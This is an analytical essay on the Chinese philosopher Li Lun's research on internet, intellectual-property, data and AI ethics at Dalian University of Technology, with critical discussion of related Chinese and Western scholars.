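# Li Lun's research on the ethics of computing, data and artificial intelligence

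## Li Lun, the Dalian centre and the study of technology ethics in China

Li Lun (李伦) is a philosopher at Dalian University of Technology, in Liaoning, north-eastern China, who writes about the ethics of computing. Li started with the internet in 2000 and later took up big data, algorithms and artificial intelligence. Li examines what people could lose as more of life depends on these systems, and which rules or designs would protect them. Li also directs research on the subject at Dalian and edits a book series about it.

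Computer and information ethics studies the moral questions that computers, networks and the handling of information raise. Deborah Johnson (2010), in *计算机伦理* ("Computer Ethics"), a survey of the field in Chinese translation, begins with the philosopher James Moor's 1985 point that computers let people do new things that no rule covers at first. For example, there may be no rule on whether a company can sell records of its customers' online purchases. Moor called such a gap a policy vacuum, and many people in the field see their job as helping to fill it. Johnson adds that computers can also change the character of familiar acts. Employers normally check on staff, but software that records every keystroke changes the nature of the checking, so the interests of both sides need to be weighed again. Similarly, copying a program without permission differs from stealing a car because the owner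 still has the program.

Chinese scholars mostly use a broader term for such work, 科技伦理 (*keji lunli*), the ethics of science and technology, or technology ethics for short. The term is so broad that people often mean different things by it. In *科技伦理研究的身份困境分析* ("The Identity Dilemma in S&T Ethics Research"), Wang Shuo (2026) writes that some scholars mean the professional rules scientists set for themselves, above all research integrity, while others mean responsibility for the effects of new technologies. Wang, a doctoral student at Tsinghua University, thinks the term now extends beyond both to a social ethics for a society that science and technology have reshaped.

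Chinese scholars now publish much more on technology ethics than they used to. Wang counted 7,103 papers in China's core journals up to 2024. By Wang's ratios, about 4,200 of them date from 2019 or later, after the 2018 scandal in which the scientist He Jiankui produced gene-edited babies. Wang's search terms included medical ethics, bioethics and research integrity, so a good share of those papers may have nothing to do with computing. The terms did not include "internet ethics", so the count could easily have missed Li's early papers.

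### From Hunan to Dalian

Li's early papers came from the ethics institute of Hunan Normal University. One of them, written with Tang Yizhi in 2000, treated the internet as a living environment that needs moral protection. Li was still at the institute in 2005, when the author's note to Li's conference report *中国科技伦理研究范式回归的契机* described Li as a professor working on technology ethics and the philosophy of science and technology. It is unclear when Li moved to Dalian, but by August 2022 Li was leading a provincial research project there.

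Dalian already had people in the field. Liu Zeyuan, a professor at the university, spoke at the 2005 conference about a turn towards ethics among philosophers of technology and proposed eight research topics. Wang Guoyu, who now directs Fudan University's institute for technology ethics in Shanghai, taught at Dalian's School of Humanities from 2002 to 2017, according to Fudan.

Dalian University of Technology has a centre for technology ethics and technology management, which also covers science policy and has the status of a key research base and a think-tank base in Liaoning province. Its sister centre studies the ethical, legal and social issues (ELSI) of big data, artificial intelligence and other new technologies. The university calls this ELSI research, a label that goes back to the Human Genome Project in the United States in the 1990s, where researchers asked how genetic technology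 would affect privacy, fairness and the law. Wang Shuo observes that scholars outside China seldom call themselves technology ethicists, and that the nearest counterparts are the ELSI community and the "responsible research and innovation" community, which takes its name from a phrase in the European Union's research funding. The ELSI label therefore makes Dalian's work on AI easier for foreign colleagues to place.

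The university describes both centres in a single notice, which names Li, dean of the School of Humanities, as director and Wang Xianwen as deputy director. The notice is undated but was online in November 2025. It is uncertain whether Li still holds both posts at the end of 2026.

According to the same notice, Dalian heads two national committees: the technology ethics committee of the Chinese Society for Ethics, and the Chinese Society for Dialectics of Nature's committee on the ethics of science, technology and engineering. ("Dialectics of nature" is the Marxist name under which Chinese scholars have long studied the philosophy of science and technology.) Wang Shuo describes ethicists and philosophers of science as the two main forces in Chinese technology ethics, and says that they rarely met until the subject became fashionable. Dalian is therefore unusual in chairing a committee in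 each field. The engineering ethics committee also helped to organise the launch of the book series that Li edits, according to Dalian University of Technology's *Internet、Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data Release Conference*.

The older centre (科技伦理与科技管理研究中心) publishes a good deal of work outside ethics, although "ethics" comes first in its name. Its publication list (*论文成果*) contains 230 papers. The last ten are all about measuring science or analysing patents, and include an entropy measure for research on the h-index (a score based on a scholar's citations), a map of Britain's changing role in European science, and several studies of patent citations. These ten are a poor sample of the whole list, but they show that Li's centre includes researchers who do quantitative work on science and patents.

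According to Dalian University of Technology's *辽宁省科技伦理治理现状与对策研究* (2022), Li led a project called "The State of Technology Ethics Governance in Liaoning Province and Measures to Improve It" with ten other participants, including Wang Xianwen, and the provincial science and technology department funded it. The department approved the project on 2 August 2022, and the team was due to finish in March 2023 but finished at the end of November. The university's entry lists no findings, so what the team learned about how Liaoning's universities, hospitals or firms handle ethics remains unknown. That is a pity, because Chinese technology ethics has been short of studies such as surveys of actual practice in one province.

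### Li's argument about method

In September 2005 about forty scholars and editors met for four days in Zhangjiajie, Hunan, to discuss technology ethics. The papers covered subjects from cloning and liver transplants to nanotechnology and the internet; Li's was about free software. Li's report on the meeting for the journal 伦理学研究 (*Studies in Ethics*) mostly summarises what others said, but it ends with Li's own argument about how the field should work.

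Li begins with the question of who judges technology ethics. Theoretical ethicists answer to other philosophers, but people who work in technology ethics also answer to scientists and engineers. The scientists want help with an actual problem, while the philosophers want philosophy. Li thinks it is hard to provide both at once, and says the field had been stuck producing either case studies and empirical work or theory. Scientists dismissed the results as failing to get at the real problem, and philosophers found them shallow.

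Li thought part of the problem was that ethicists and scientists had no contact with each other. General ethicists also had little contact with specialists in medical ethics, as did ethicists with philosophers of science. Li wants these groups to meet and expects them to disagree, because the field needs the disagreements in order to advance. Li calls this exchange between disciplines a "return" (回归) because, in Li's view, the subject had always required it and scholars had neglected the requirement. Li also wants individual scholars to combine approaches, and praises participants who joined case analysis to theory in their own papers, while granting that the attempts might be immature.

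The session on cloning is an example of how scientists and philosophers contributed different things to the discussion. Chen Dayuan, a zoologist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, wanted a law against cloning human beings, precise conditions for the therapeutic cloning of embryos, and faster development of animal cloning as an industry. A legislator could use these distinctions. Xu Zongliang, a philosopher at Fudan University, also rejected human cloning, but on the ground that it violates human dignity, which does not depend on how well the technique works. Xu objected to people who defend human cloning by pointing to good purposes and consequences. Li does not record whether either of them changed the other's mind.

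The conference provides little evidence, and the least in Li's own area. Li names only two scientists, Chen and the medical geneticist Zhang Sizhong, both from the life sciences, and identifies no computer scientist among the speakers. Li reports two papers on cyberspace and software, one by Li and one by Duan Weiwen of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who proposed an ethics of cyberspace based on a just information environment.

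Yet the case for ethicists and engineers working together is probably stronger in computing than in any other field the conference covered. Johnson denies that a computer ethicist can simply apply an existing principle, because often nobody has yet worked out what the act in question is. If a player in an online game has one character attack another and the other players are outraged, someone has to understand the game before they can say what the player has done. Johnson also cites a study by Lucas Introna and Helen Nissenbaum, who found value choices in the design of search engines. Users do not see those choices, ethicists who cannot follow the engineering will miss them, and engineers with no training in ethics may not recognise them as choices.

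Li doesn't say what participants should do once they disagree. A paper from the same conference offers part of an answer. In it, Liu Huajie of Peking University argued that logic and the results of natural science are not enough to derive what ought to be done from what is the case, so scientists should have a say in environmental ethics but no automatic priority. This argument rules out leaving the decision to the experts, but it doesn't provide a way to decide.

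### Wang Shuo's call for evidence

Twenty years later, Wang Shuo finds that half of Li's complaint still applies. Wang says most Chinese work in technology ethics is normative. It discusses what people ought to do in general and abstract terms, an approach inherited from its parent disciplines. Wang values this work for its insight into basic questions but thinks it guides governance badly. The main example is AI, for which organisations around the world issued more than 200 sets of ethics guidelines and recommendations between 2016 and 2022. These repeat the same principles, and Wang sees few concrete measures resulting from them.

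Wang has a different judge in mind from Li's two. Li worried about whether scientists and philosophers would respect the work. Wang worries about whether a ministry or an ethics committee can use it, and proposes four kinds of empirical research to make it usable:

- Questionnaires, to track what different groups think. Tsinghua surveyed 3,000 people about science and technology in 2023 and 5,000 university students about technology ethics in 2024.
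- Case studies, with interviews or long observation. Chinese sociologists have shown in this way how algorithms control the work of food-delivery riders.
- Analysis of large bodies of social media posts, which can follow opinion as a scandal unfolds.
- Experiments and simulations. The Moral Machine, a project of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked people in many countries how a self-driving car should choose between victims. Wang regards it as still a thought experiment and has more hope of simulations in which many AI agents interact.

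The proposal is sensible as far as it goes, though we can learn about people from a simulated town only to the extent that its agents behave like them. One of Wang's own examples shows a harder problem. Officials and experts condemned He Jiankui's experiment on babies, but an analysis of online discussion found that part of the public disagreed, because they cared more about a national lead in the technology than about international ethical standards. A regulator should want to know that, but the finding does not establish whether those people were right, and a larger sample would not either. Wang hopes that empirical research can break down the opposition between fact and value, and appeals to the sociologists Auguste Comte and Émile Durkheim, but they give reasons only for the smaller claim that social facts can be studied scientifically. Liu Huajie's 2005 objection applies here too, with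 opinion polls in place of natural science.

Wang also does not test the charge that normative work fails in practice. The number of guidelines shows that organisations repeat themselves. To show that the principles had no effect, Wang would have to trace some of them and find that they did not change laws, review boards or products. A project like Li's in Liaoning could have done this on a small scale if its team looked at what review boards do.

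Dalian has produced research of the kind Wang wants. Liu Shengbo, of the university's institute of higher education, lists the paper *高校理工科学生科技伦理意识的问题与对策*, a questionnaire study of how aware science and engineering students are of technology ethics. So the contrast between an old normative school and a new empirical one is too simple, at least for this university.

Li and Wang largely agree on how to organise the field. Wang opposes turning technology ethics into a separate discipline with its own name and departments. Chinese scholars tried that with science and technology studies around the turn of the century and had trouble with resources, assessment and the training of students. Wang prefers an open field that many disciplines share.

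The field now has a national body, the China Society for Science and Technology Ethics, which Wang described as still in preparation. It was founded on 27 November 2026 at Fudan University. Wen Jinghua and Fan Xianglong (2026), in *推动科技向上向善 中国科技伦理学会成立*, trace it to a 2022 directive in which the Communist Party leadership and the government called for such a society. Its first president, Mei Hong, gave a reason for it close to Li's. Gao Yali (2026), in *中国科技伦理学会成立 梅宏院士担任首任理事长*, quotes Mei as saying that the society can connect researchers more widely and help disciplines share knowledge and practical experience, links that people in the field evidently still felt they lacked twenty-one years after Zhangjiajie.

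At the society's first annual meeting, held alongside the founding, Jiang Xiaojuan of the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences put Wang's point more bluntly. Liu Yin (2026), in *凝聚跨学科力量 服务国家科技伦理治理*, reports Jiang as saying that technology ethics has enough consensus but too little action, and that the principles exist but there are no concrete standards for measuring whether anyone meets them. This is not quite independent support for Wang, who had cited an earlier article of Jiang's for much the same claim. Jiang's remedy also differs from Wang's. It relies less on research methods than on dividing up the work of governing technology among markets, social groups and citizens, while the government polices the few things that no one may do.

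## Principles for the internet as a living environment

Five years before the Zhangjiajie meeting, Li had already written a paper with Tang Yizhi, who worked in the computer department of Hunan University. In *"网络生态危机"与网络生态伦理初探*, Li and Tang (2000) call the internet humanity's "second living space", after the natural world. They think people should protect it as they have learned to protect nature, and they name this view network ecological ethics.

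Most people at the time still saw the internet as a technology or a medium. Li and Tang thought this explained why hardly anyone condemned damage to it as they would condemn damage to a forest.

### The crisis and its causes

Li and Tang describe a crisis that takes five forms. People pollute the network with junk mail, rumours, false information and pornography. Viruses, intruders and criminals make it insecure; the "Love Bug" virus had just done more than a billion dollars' worth of damage in a few days. Privacy is shrinking, because whatever people do online leaves a trail of information that businesses value. There is too much information, yet too little of it is usable. Finally, a few strong cultures threaten to crowd out the others.

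Li and Tang compare cultural diversity to biodiversity and argue that without it people would have no reason to share, so the network would shrink. This argument is odd, because two people from the same town know different things and have plenty to tell each other. A better reason to protect a small culture is that its members would lose something if it disappeared, and they come closer to this when they later list the survival of cultures under justice.

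Li and Tang blame the crisis partly on immature technology and slow legislation, but they focus on ideas. They repeat the American writer Theodore Roszak's charge that people worship information without knowing what they want it for, and add that such people even admire those who do damage skilfully. They also blame the spread of hacker philosophy, which the journalist Steven Levy summed up in six tenets, among them unlimited access to computers and distrust of authority. Taken to extremes, these beliefs excuse breaking into other people's systems. Many people also confuse the virtual with the unreal, and see no reason to worry about the network because nobody can eat or wear it.

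Without regulation, some internet users do whatever they like, but too much regulation would destroy the freedom and sharing that make the network worth having. National rules also conflict. For example, an adult site that is legal in one country reaches people in countries that ban it.

Money is largely missing from these causes. People can send junk mail without worshipping information or having heard of Levy. Sending a million messages costs almost nothing, and a few replies pay for it. Li and Tang notice that businesses seek personal data for profit, but they don't include this motive in their explanation. The omission matters for the remedy, because a change in attitudes will do little about people who do these things for a living.

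### Five principles

Li and Tang borrow from ecological ethics and bioethics, and adapt what they borrow to the network:

- No harm. Nobody should use computers or networks to harm other people or the network itself, directly or indirectly. Li and Tang call this the moral minimum and the first test of any act online. They cite Richard Spinello, an American writer on computer ethics, who finds the principle helpful in analysing dilemmas.
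- Justice. Users should consider other users, websites and later generations, who ought to inherit a clean network. Justice also covers the gap between people who control information and people who have none, the allocation of network resources, and the survival of different cultures.
- Respect. The person at the other end is a human being, and nobody may treat that person as a string of digits to manipulate. Privacy rests on people's right to control information about themselves and on other people's respect for it.
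- Permission. This comes from the bioethicist H. Tristram Engelhardt. People in a secular, pluralist society do not share one morality, so authority to act on others can come only from their consent. Entering someone's system without authorisation is therefore wrong.
- Sustainable development. Whatever people do online must leave the network able to go on developing healthily. Li and Tang make this the highest goal. Many people in 2000 feared that the internet was a bubble.

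Much of the list was standard. In their 2007 review of research on network morality, *网络道德研究现状与趋势*, Wu Yuan, Wang Ling and Chen Youqing list the field's distinctive principles as no harm, autonomy, informed consent and justice. Sustainable development is the addition that owes most to the idea of the network as an environment. None of the five principles is a general duty to do good, for example by helping a stranger remove a virus.

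### A free service that collects data

Suppose a company offers free email. In return it records whom its users write to and what they read, and it uses the records to sell advertising.

At first the company may harm nobody, since an advertisement for shoes does little damage. But if the records leak, or an insurer buys them and learns of an illness, the user could suffer badly. Li and Tang count indirect harm too, so a company that collects more data than it can protect is probably already breaking the no-harm principle.

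Free email has mixed effects when judged by the principle of justice. It gives access to people who could not have paid for it, which narrows the gap between those with information and those without. But the company learns a great deal about its users while they learn little about the company, which widens the gap again.

Li and Tang discuss free services under the principle of respect. They ask whether the provider has unlimited rights over the people it serves, and they identify the problem as paternalism, long condemned in medical ethics. That term would not fit this company. A paternalistic doctor overrides a patient for the patient's own good, whereas the company collects data for its own profit. The simpler objection from respect is that the company treats people as a source of data.

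Under the permission principle, the company has the authority it needs over its users if they understood the terms they accepted when they signed up. Yet Li and Tang also observe that people online often have no choice but to hand over private information, and accepting the terms means little if every provider has the same ones. The company also records people who write to its users, although they never accepted any terms.

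Sustainable development depends on facts that were hard to know in 2000. Advertising pays for the service and helps the network grow, but people who lose trust in such services may avoid online commerce, a concern raised at the start of the paper.

If the company secretly sold medical details to an insurer, it would be wrong under all the principles, because the sale would do harm, show no respect, lack permission and damage trust. The principles conflict if most users refuse to let the company collect data and the service cannot survive without it. The principle of permission would then require the company to stop, while sustainable development might require it to continue.

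Li and Tang give no rule for such conflicts. They set a lowest standard, no harm, and a highest goal, the network's continued development, but these do not rank the principles. If the highest goal overrides everything else, the company may ignore its users' refusal for the good of the network, and consent is no longer the source of authority. If consent always prevails, many of the duties of justice become optional, because a rich firm that never agreed to share resources with poorer countries could decline to do so. It would be more sensible to treat no harm and permission as limits and pursue development within them, though this leaves open how much can be required of people for the sake of justice without their consent. In 2018 Li returned to people's control of their data with a rights-based data ethics.

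### How far the ecological analogy holds

*网络技术的伦理问题与伦理关怀* (2003) also compares the internet to a living space, as Li and Tang do. The comparison works best for junk mail. One message takes only a second of its reader's time, but millions of them clog the lines and bury the mail that people want. Pollution often builds up in the same way, from acts that each do little harm. A rule that covers only what one person does to another would not address this combined harm. Li and Tang are also right that no country can clean up its own part of the network alone.

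The idea of balance is weaker. Li and Tang want a dynamic balance between people and information, but they don't say what should balance with what, or how to tell whether it does. People built the network and can rebuild it, so a better mail filter may do more against junk mail than any appeal to "treat the network kindly", the paper's closing slogan.

"Pollution" is a risky word for speech. Hardly anyone defends mercury in a river, but Li and Tang count rumours and pornography as pollution, along with junk mail. Some rumours turn out to be true, and Li and Tang note that adult sites are legal in some places. A government that calls a kind of speech pollution can remove it without showing whom it harms. The permission principle should limit this, at least where willing adults visit a lawful site, so the metaphor and the principles can lead to opposite conclusions.

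Environmental ethicists have similarly debated the claims of wholes and individuals. *当代中国应用伦理学研究现状及其展望*, Lu Feng's survey of applied ethics in China, reports that holists start from people's dependence on the ecosystem, while critics such as the philosopher Tom Regan warn of "environmental fascism", in which individuals count for too little. Lu, who is sympathetic to holism, answers that people may kill some grazing animals to save a region's plants, but that all human beings have equal basic rights. On this view, holism has little application online, because the inhabitants Li and Tang have in mind are all people with equal basic rights.

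Li and Tang mostly avoid the danger. For them, an ecological network suits human nature, and its subjects are people, not machines. The philosopher Luciano Floridi uses "ecological" much more broadly. In a review of *The Cambridge Handbook of Information and Computer Ethics*, Spinello describes Floridi's "ecological macroethics" as centred on being and applying to all of reality. Li and Tang's version is narrower and easier to defend, though in their sense "ecological" adds little to an ordinary concern for the people who use the network.

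### The digital dilemma

Li later looked for principles on who may copy what. Li (2008), in *"数字困境"与网络知识产权伦理原则*, takes the idea of a "digital dilemma" from Spinello. The internet makes it easier to infringe intellectual property and easier for owners to prevent sharing. With a little code, someone can show another person's web page inside their own site as if they had written it, but an owner can put a page behind a password. Some people had proposed requiring authorisation for every page a browser loads, since loading a page makes a copy. Li says this would in effect shut the network down.

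Li traces the dilemma to the nature of intellectual property. An owner can exclude others, but only for a limited time and within a territory, and the law leaves some room for fair use. People who see only the right to exclude want ever stronger protection, and those who see only its limits copy as they please. Li therefore proposes three principles: respect for intellectual property, respect for free sharing, and a balance between them.

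Li gives three arguments for intellectual property, all drawn from Spinello. John Locke held that people have a natural right to what their labour produces, and Li extends this from land to ideas. G. W. F. Hegel saw property as the outward expression of a person's will, a view that suits novels and perhaps source code (the program text that programmers write). Utilitarians say that people will create less if they cannot earn anything from it. Li's example is Windows, which Li says cost Microsoft about $500 million to develop and costs almost nothing to copy. If rivals could copy it and sell it cheaply, Microsoft would never recover the money and would not invest again.

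These arguments support different rights. Locke's and Hegel's, as Li presents them, contain no reason for the right to expire. The utilitarian argument justifies only as much protection as is needed to get useful work made. Li could have used that standard to measure the balance, but does not develop the idea.

In support of sharing, Li complains that large companies use strong protection to shield their monopolies. Li says that software piracy was serious in the United States in the 1970s and that the country tightened its rules once it had a software industry to protect. Li thinks China should likewise fit its rules to its own stage of development. But Li rejects the radical view that free sharing means sharing free of charge. Li considers closure the opposite of sharing, so people can share an open work whether or not they pay for it, while paying for a closed work does not make it open.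 Li's own earlier work contained the same confusion about "free". In 2000 Li and Tang translated one of Levy's tenets as saying that all information should be 免费 (free of charge), where Levy wrote only "free".

Li also argues that property and sharing support each other, because inventors kept their methods secret until a legal right made it safe to publish them. This is a good argument for patents, since an inventor has to disclose the invention to get one. It is much weaker for commercial software, because a company can hold the copyright in a program and still keep the source code secret. This is true of Windows, Li's main example of property worth protecting.

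The balance is hard to find. Li first says that the internet shifts it towards owners by giving them new ways to profit. Later Li says that each new technology, from printing to the internet, naturally shifts it towards the public, which is why most reforms of the law strengthen owners' rights. Both could be true of different technologies or markets, but a legislator needs to know which way the balance has shifted before correcting it. Li leaves ethicists to work out which rights people ought to have and how closely the law should follow them, and expects people to respect legal rights more when these roughly match the rights people ought to have.

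Peng Lijing (2009), in *知识产权价值追求中的二律背反*, is less hopeful than Li. Peng thinks intellectual property pursues both freedom and equality and that the two conflict, for instance when one person's exclusive knowledge blocks everyone's equal access to it. Peng believes no reform can remove the conflict. Li also describes a constant tension, so they may differ mainly in emphasis, but Peng makes it clearer that someone loses whenever the balance shifts.

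### Free software and the ethos of science

Li opened the talk at Zhangjiajie by asking how a movement as idealistic as free software could arise while science was becoming more commercial. According to Li's summary in the conference report, the movement's members were trying to revive the ethos of science in software. The movement then influenced science by prompting calls for "open science" against secrecy and strong intellectual property.

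The resemblance fits the sociologist Robert Merton's classic account of that ethos, in which scientists treat findings as common property and check each other's claims. Programmers who publish their source code let others do both. But this does not show why the movement began, and its founder, Richard Stallman, gives a different reason. In *RMS 珠海演讲听译* (2009), a transcript of a talk in Zhuhai, Stallman says that non-free software keeps its users divided, because they may not share copies, and helpless, because they cannot study or change the program. His claim is about the freedom of all computer users, including those with no interest in science. Li's explanation may be true of some programmers, but it needs evidence of what they thought they were doing.

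Li's talk and the 2008 chapter are partly consistent. Li and Stallman agree that "free" means 自由 (at liberty), not 免费 (free of charge), and that owners have too much control. Free software also offers good support for Li's claim that property and sharing can help each other, because copyleft licences depend on copyright. The author uses copyright to require anyone who passes the program on to pass on the same freedoms. Li does not use this example in the chapter.

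Li and Stallman disagree about whether closed software is acceptable. Li defends Microsoft's right to stop others from copying the Windows source code, while Stallman calls all such software "user-subjugating". Free software also weakens Li's utilitarian argument. Chen Shunling (2006), in *Freedom as in a Self-sustainable Community*, writes that the movement's success has challenged the utilitarian values that copyright law presumes. If people write valuable programs without the prospect of exclusive sales, exclusive rights are not always necessary. They may still be necessary for some work, which is enough for Li to defend a limited right. Someone could therefore consistently admire free software and accept Windows, but would have to reject Stallman's view that users are owed the source code.

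### Virtue, and whether network ethics is new

Li also wrote a book, 鼠标下的德性 (roughly, "Virtue under the Mouse"), published in Nanchang by Jiangxi People's Publishing House in 2002. No contents page or review has been found, so its structure and main thesis are uncertain. Wu and colleagues cite it for the view that rule by virtue, together with self-discipline, is a good way to bring order to cyberspace. This matches the 2000 paper, in which Li and Tang say that the crisis would ease considerably if people disciplined themselves. Lu uses the book's title as a phrase, without naming Li, and writes of the need both to cultivate such virtue and to have rules that actually bind people.

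Self-discipline is attractive where nobody is watching, but it is also hardest to maintain there. In *网络伦理：虚拟与现实*, Wang Zhiping points out that people online can hide or falsify their identities, which makes it difficult to hold them to account for lying or stealing. Wang also concludes that users need self-discipline, but adds technical barriers, law and education. That seems wiser, because in the email example the users' good character would not change the company's business.

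Wang Zhiping, however, argues that the network needs an extension of existing morality, not a new kind of ethics. Wang's evidence is a well-known set of ten commandments for computer users from an American computer ethics institute. They tell people not to use a computer to harm others, steal or bear false witness, all of which older moral rules already forbid.

Wang Zhiping is largely right about the rules themselves, and Li and Tang's list supports the case, since they took most of it from older fields. Even their concern for the shared environment has a precedent in the ordinary rule against littering. But the ten commandments are weak evidence that old rules are enough, because their authors chose wrongs that everyone already recognised. It is harder to find an old rule that settles whether loading a web page counts as copying it. Wang Zhiping also recognises that respect for property,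 secrecy and free communication repeatedly conflict online but, like Li and Tang, has no rule for ranking them.

Li and Chen Tao (2005) draw finer distinctions in *"网恋"及其伦理问题辨析*, a paper on online romance. They separate love that people conduct through the network from love that exists only there. They also sort the ethical problems into types and propose different responses to them. A couple who meet online and then marry can rely mostly on familiar rules about honesty and fidelity. It is less clear what two people owe each other if they know each other only under invented names and never intend to meet.

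## Data, rights and the criticism of dataism

In 2000 Li and Tang complained that people worship information without knowing what they want it for. Li criticized a later form of this worship, dataism (数据主义), in *数据巨机器的“意识形态”* ("The 'Ideology' of the Data Megamachine"), published in 探索与争鸣 in 2018. Dataism is the belief that data flows are the basic reality and that more data and freer flow are good in themselves. Li opposes it with a rights-based data ethics. Li and Huang Guan followed in 2019 with *数据主义与人本主义数据伦理* ("Dataism and Humanistic Data Ethics") in 伦理学研究.

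Neither paper is easy to obtain. Only citations of them and what is probably the 2019 paper's reference list have turned up, so any account of Li's reasoning is partly a reconstruction. The list includes works by the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the columnist David Brooks and the media scholar José van Dijck, who all wrote about dataism, and by the design researcher Batya Friedman.

### What dataists believe

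Harari's version of dataism is the most sweeping. In a passage from *Homo Deus* that Miessler quotes in *some thoughts on dataism*, dataists hold that the universe consists of data flows and that a thing's value depends on what it contributes to data processing. By that standard, a happy life that leaves no record is worth very little. In a passage from his *Financial Times* essay on the subject, which *#Dataism* reproduces, Harari recalls that humanists such as Rousseau made people's own feelings the highest authority, and says that dataists transfer that authority to algorithms and big data. In a passage that Briggs quotes in *The New Religion Of Dataism*, the most extreme dataists think humanity's calling is to build an all-encompassing data-processing system and then merge into it. Harari attributes this creed to Silicon Valley "prophets" and does not claim that most people hold it.

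Briggs credits Harari with coining the word, but Brooks had used it three years earlier in a *New York Times* column. Brooks used "data-ism" to describe the cultural assumptions that people should measure whatever they can, that data filter out emotion and ideology, and that data will help us foretell the future. He was sceptical about using data to predict the future but thought data were good at correcting intuition. For example, candidates believe that advertising wins elections, but political scientists who studied the 2004 campaign found that 1,000 extra commercials in a county gave a candidate an advantage of only 0.19 percent.

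In *Datafication, dataism and dataveillance*, van Dijck (2014) describes dataism as a widespread secular belief that online data measure human behaviour objectively, combined with trust in the institutions that collect the data. Van Dijck challenges the claim of objectivity using a study of people who had typed "home mortgage" into a search engine. Over six months, their searches moved on to insurance and taxes, then to furnishings, and finally to pools and patio accessories. Van Dijck argues that the researchers had framed this pattern, which seems to emerge from the data by itself, with an unspoken advertiser's question about what new homeowners need to buy. Someone worried about household debt could have looked for something else in the same searches.

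### From free data to lost privacy

The historian Lewis Mumford used "megamachine" to mean a large organisation whose parts are human beings, such as the workforce that built the pyramids. Li presumably means that people now serve as parts of a data system, and that dataism makes this look natural.

The threat to privacy can be reconstructed from the claim that the free flow of data is good in itself. Ordinarily, a company that wants someone's medical record has to give a reason for having it, but on this view the patient has to give a reason for withholding it. The patient may not even know what there is to withhold. Van Dijck cites a study by Michal Kosinski and colleagues, who predicted people's sexual orientation, political views and drug use from what they had "liked" on Facebook. These people had disclosed a taste in music or films and probably didn't know that it revealed anything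 else.

Dataism also threatens autonomy, because someone who believes that an algorithm with enough data knows people better than they know themselves has little reason to let them decide. Medicine is a good test of this belief because its data are often excellent. Cai Yu warns in *資料理性權力、資料話語權力和資料宰製* that the reasoning of medical AI may be accepted as truth and exclude other explanations. If a patient reports pain that no test detects, a dataist may conclude that nothing is wrong, instead of treating the data as one source of evidence and continuing to look for a cause.

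Few people may be dataists in Harari's sense. In a second column, *What You'll Do Next*, Brooks (2013) wrote that most advocates of big data see it as a tool, not a worldview. A company can also sell its users' records without holding any view about what the universe consists of. If Li is criticizing the full creed, the criticism may be correct but apply to hardly anyone.

Li has a better case against van Dijck's weaker version of dataism. Van Dijck quotes computer scientists who called Twitter a "sensor" of events and a possible substitute for polling, and criticises them for neglecting how the platform selects and shapes what people post. People can make that mistake without holding any grand philosophy. But we cannot infer from a handful of research papers what engineers or officials generally believe. Zhang Chuhui, Li Zhuozhuo and Pei Lei (2025), who reviewed the literature on data ethics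 in *多学科交叉与多场景嵌入*, ask for research that connects what is the case with what ought to be. A survey of the people who build data systems would be a useful start.

### Rights and design

It is uncertain which rights Li listed in 2018. Two likely ones, people's control over information about themselves and their power to refuse, were already in the principles of 2000. Li and Tang placed the first under respect, and the second follows from the permission principle.

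Rights-based and humanistic data ethics differ in a way that could matter. In a humanistic ethics, data exist to serve human beings. On its own, this principle might allow a city to track its residents against their wishes because the tracking improves their health. A right to refuse would prevent that. But rights alone are not enough either, because people can sign them away, and a humanist would still object to a society in which nearly everyone had done so. The two positions are stronger together, though Li and Huang may not have combined them in this way.

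*大数据时代下新的“个人决定”与“知情同意”*, a paper on personal decisions and informed consent, argues that big data connects people so closely that one person's consent affects others. For example, someone who gives a genetic testing company a sample also reveals something about a brother who refused to take part, so considering only whether each person agreed leaves out the effect on the brother.

Unequal power is another difficulty. In *认真对待个人信息保护的社会结构*, Yang Jian argues that AI changes who dominates whom in a democracy, and that good results do not justify the change. Yang also argues that technology companies and governments have a duty to win back public trust. If Yang is right, individual rights will be weak unless someone also limits the companies.

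Value-sensitive design, Friedman's method of building human values into a technology during its design, could help here. Friedman, Peter Kahn and Alan Borning set it out in a 2002 technical report, which is probably among the 2019 paper's references. Designers identify whose values are at stake, including those of people who never use the product, then study what those people want and which technical features help or hinder it. For instance, a keyboard app needs to learn its user's vocabulary. If it learns on the phone and sends nothing to the company, the user has less need for a right to have the data deleted. This also protects friends who are mentioned in the messages but never accepted any terms.

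Xu Meng's *在伦理之前* gives reasons to expect less of such methods. Xu argues that machine learning has inherent technical defects, including dependence on data, bias and opacity, and that it is unfair to blame some of the resulting harms on a lack of ethical care. Xu is right that good intentions will not make an opaque model transparent. But designers also choose whether to use such a model, and Friedman's method is meant to inform that choice. A more serious problem is that a firm that makes its money from users' data has little reason to adopt a method that would leave it with less data.

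### Project 17ZDA023

The National Social Science Fund of China supports a major project (17ZDA023) on "ethical constraint mechanisms for developing the value of information in a big data environment" (大数据环境下信息价值开发的伦理约束机制研究). Li and Liu Mengdi (2025) acknowledge its funding in *超越“反向适应”*, a paper on how people adapt themselves to algorithms. Li probably leads the project, but no available record confirms this, and authors sometimes acknowledge a grant that a colleague holds. It is also not known how the project is divided into parts or whether any of its papers sets out the constraint mechanism.

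The project's name shows its general aim, which is to accept that people will extract value from information and to work out what should limit them. This position is more moderate than one might expect from a critic of a "data megamachine".

Other scholars with no known link to the project have proposed limits for the same activity. Lin Aijun and Chen Yixin (2020) write about the media in *智媒传播中信息价值开发的伦理风险及综合治理*. They call for rules for managing information, responsible innovation to guide the algorithms, and "constructive journalism" to rebuild trust. Yang Danxiu (2023), in *Research on the Ethical Constraint Mechanism for Information Value Development*, divides the risks into data risks, such as unclear boundaries between data rights, and algorithmic risks, such as discrimination. A full mechanism would also specify who checks a company and what happens if it fails the check.

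### Liu Zhiqiang on digital human rights

A rights-based ethics must explain where its rights come from. In *论“数字人权”不构成第四代人权* (2021), Liu Zhiqiang, a professor at Guangzhou University, criticizes legal scholars who call "digital human rights" a fourth generation of human rights. Liu is not known to have addressed Li, but the argument is relevant to any attempt to base data ethics on rights.

Liu begins with the three generations of human rights: civil and political rights; economic, social and cultural rights; and collective rights such as the right to development. In Liu's view, a new generation requires new holders of rights, new bearers of duties and a new relation between them. Digital rights fit the existing pattern because individuals hold them against states and companies. A data-driven blacklist that treats people as guilty before any trial threatens the old presumption of innocence,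 and a hiring algorithm that discriminates threatens the right to work.

Human rights rest on being human, and defenders of digital rights extend this moral basis to an "information person" made of data. Liu objects that if humanity consists of features that data can capture, an AI system might have them too, and people would lose the special standing that human rights were meant to protect.

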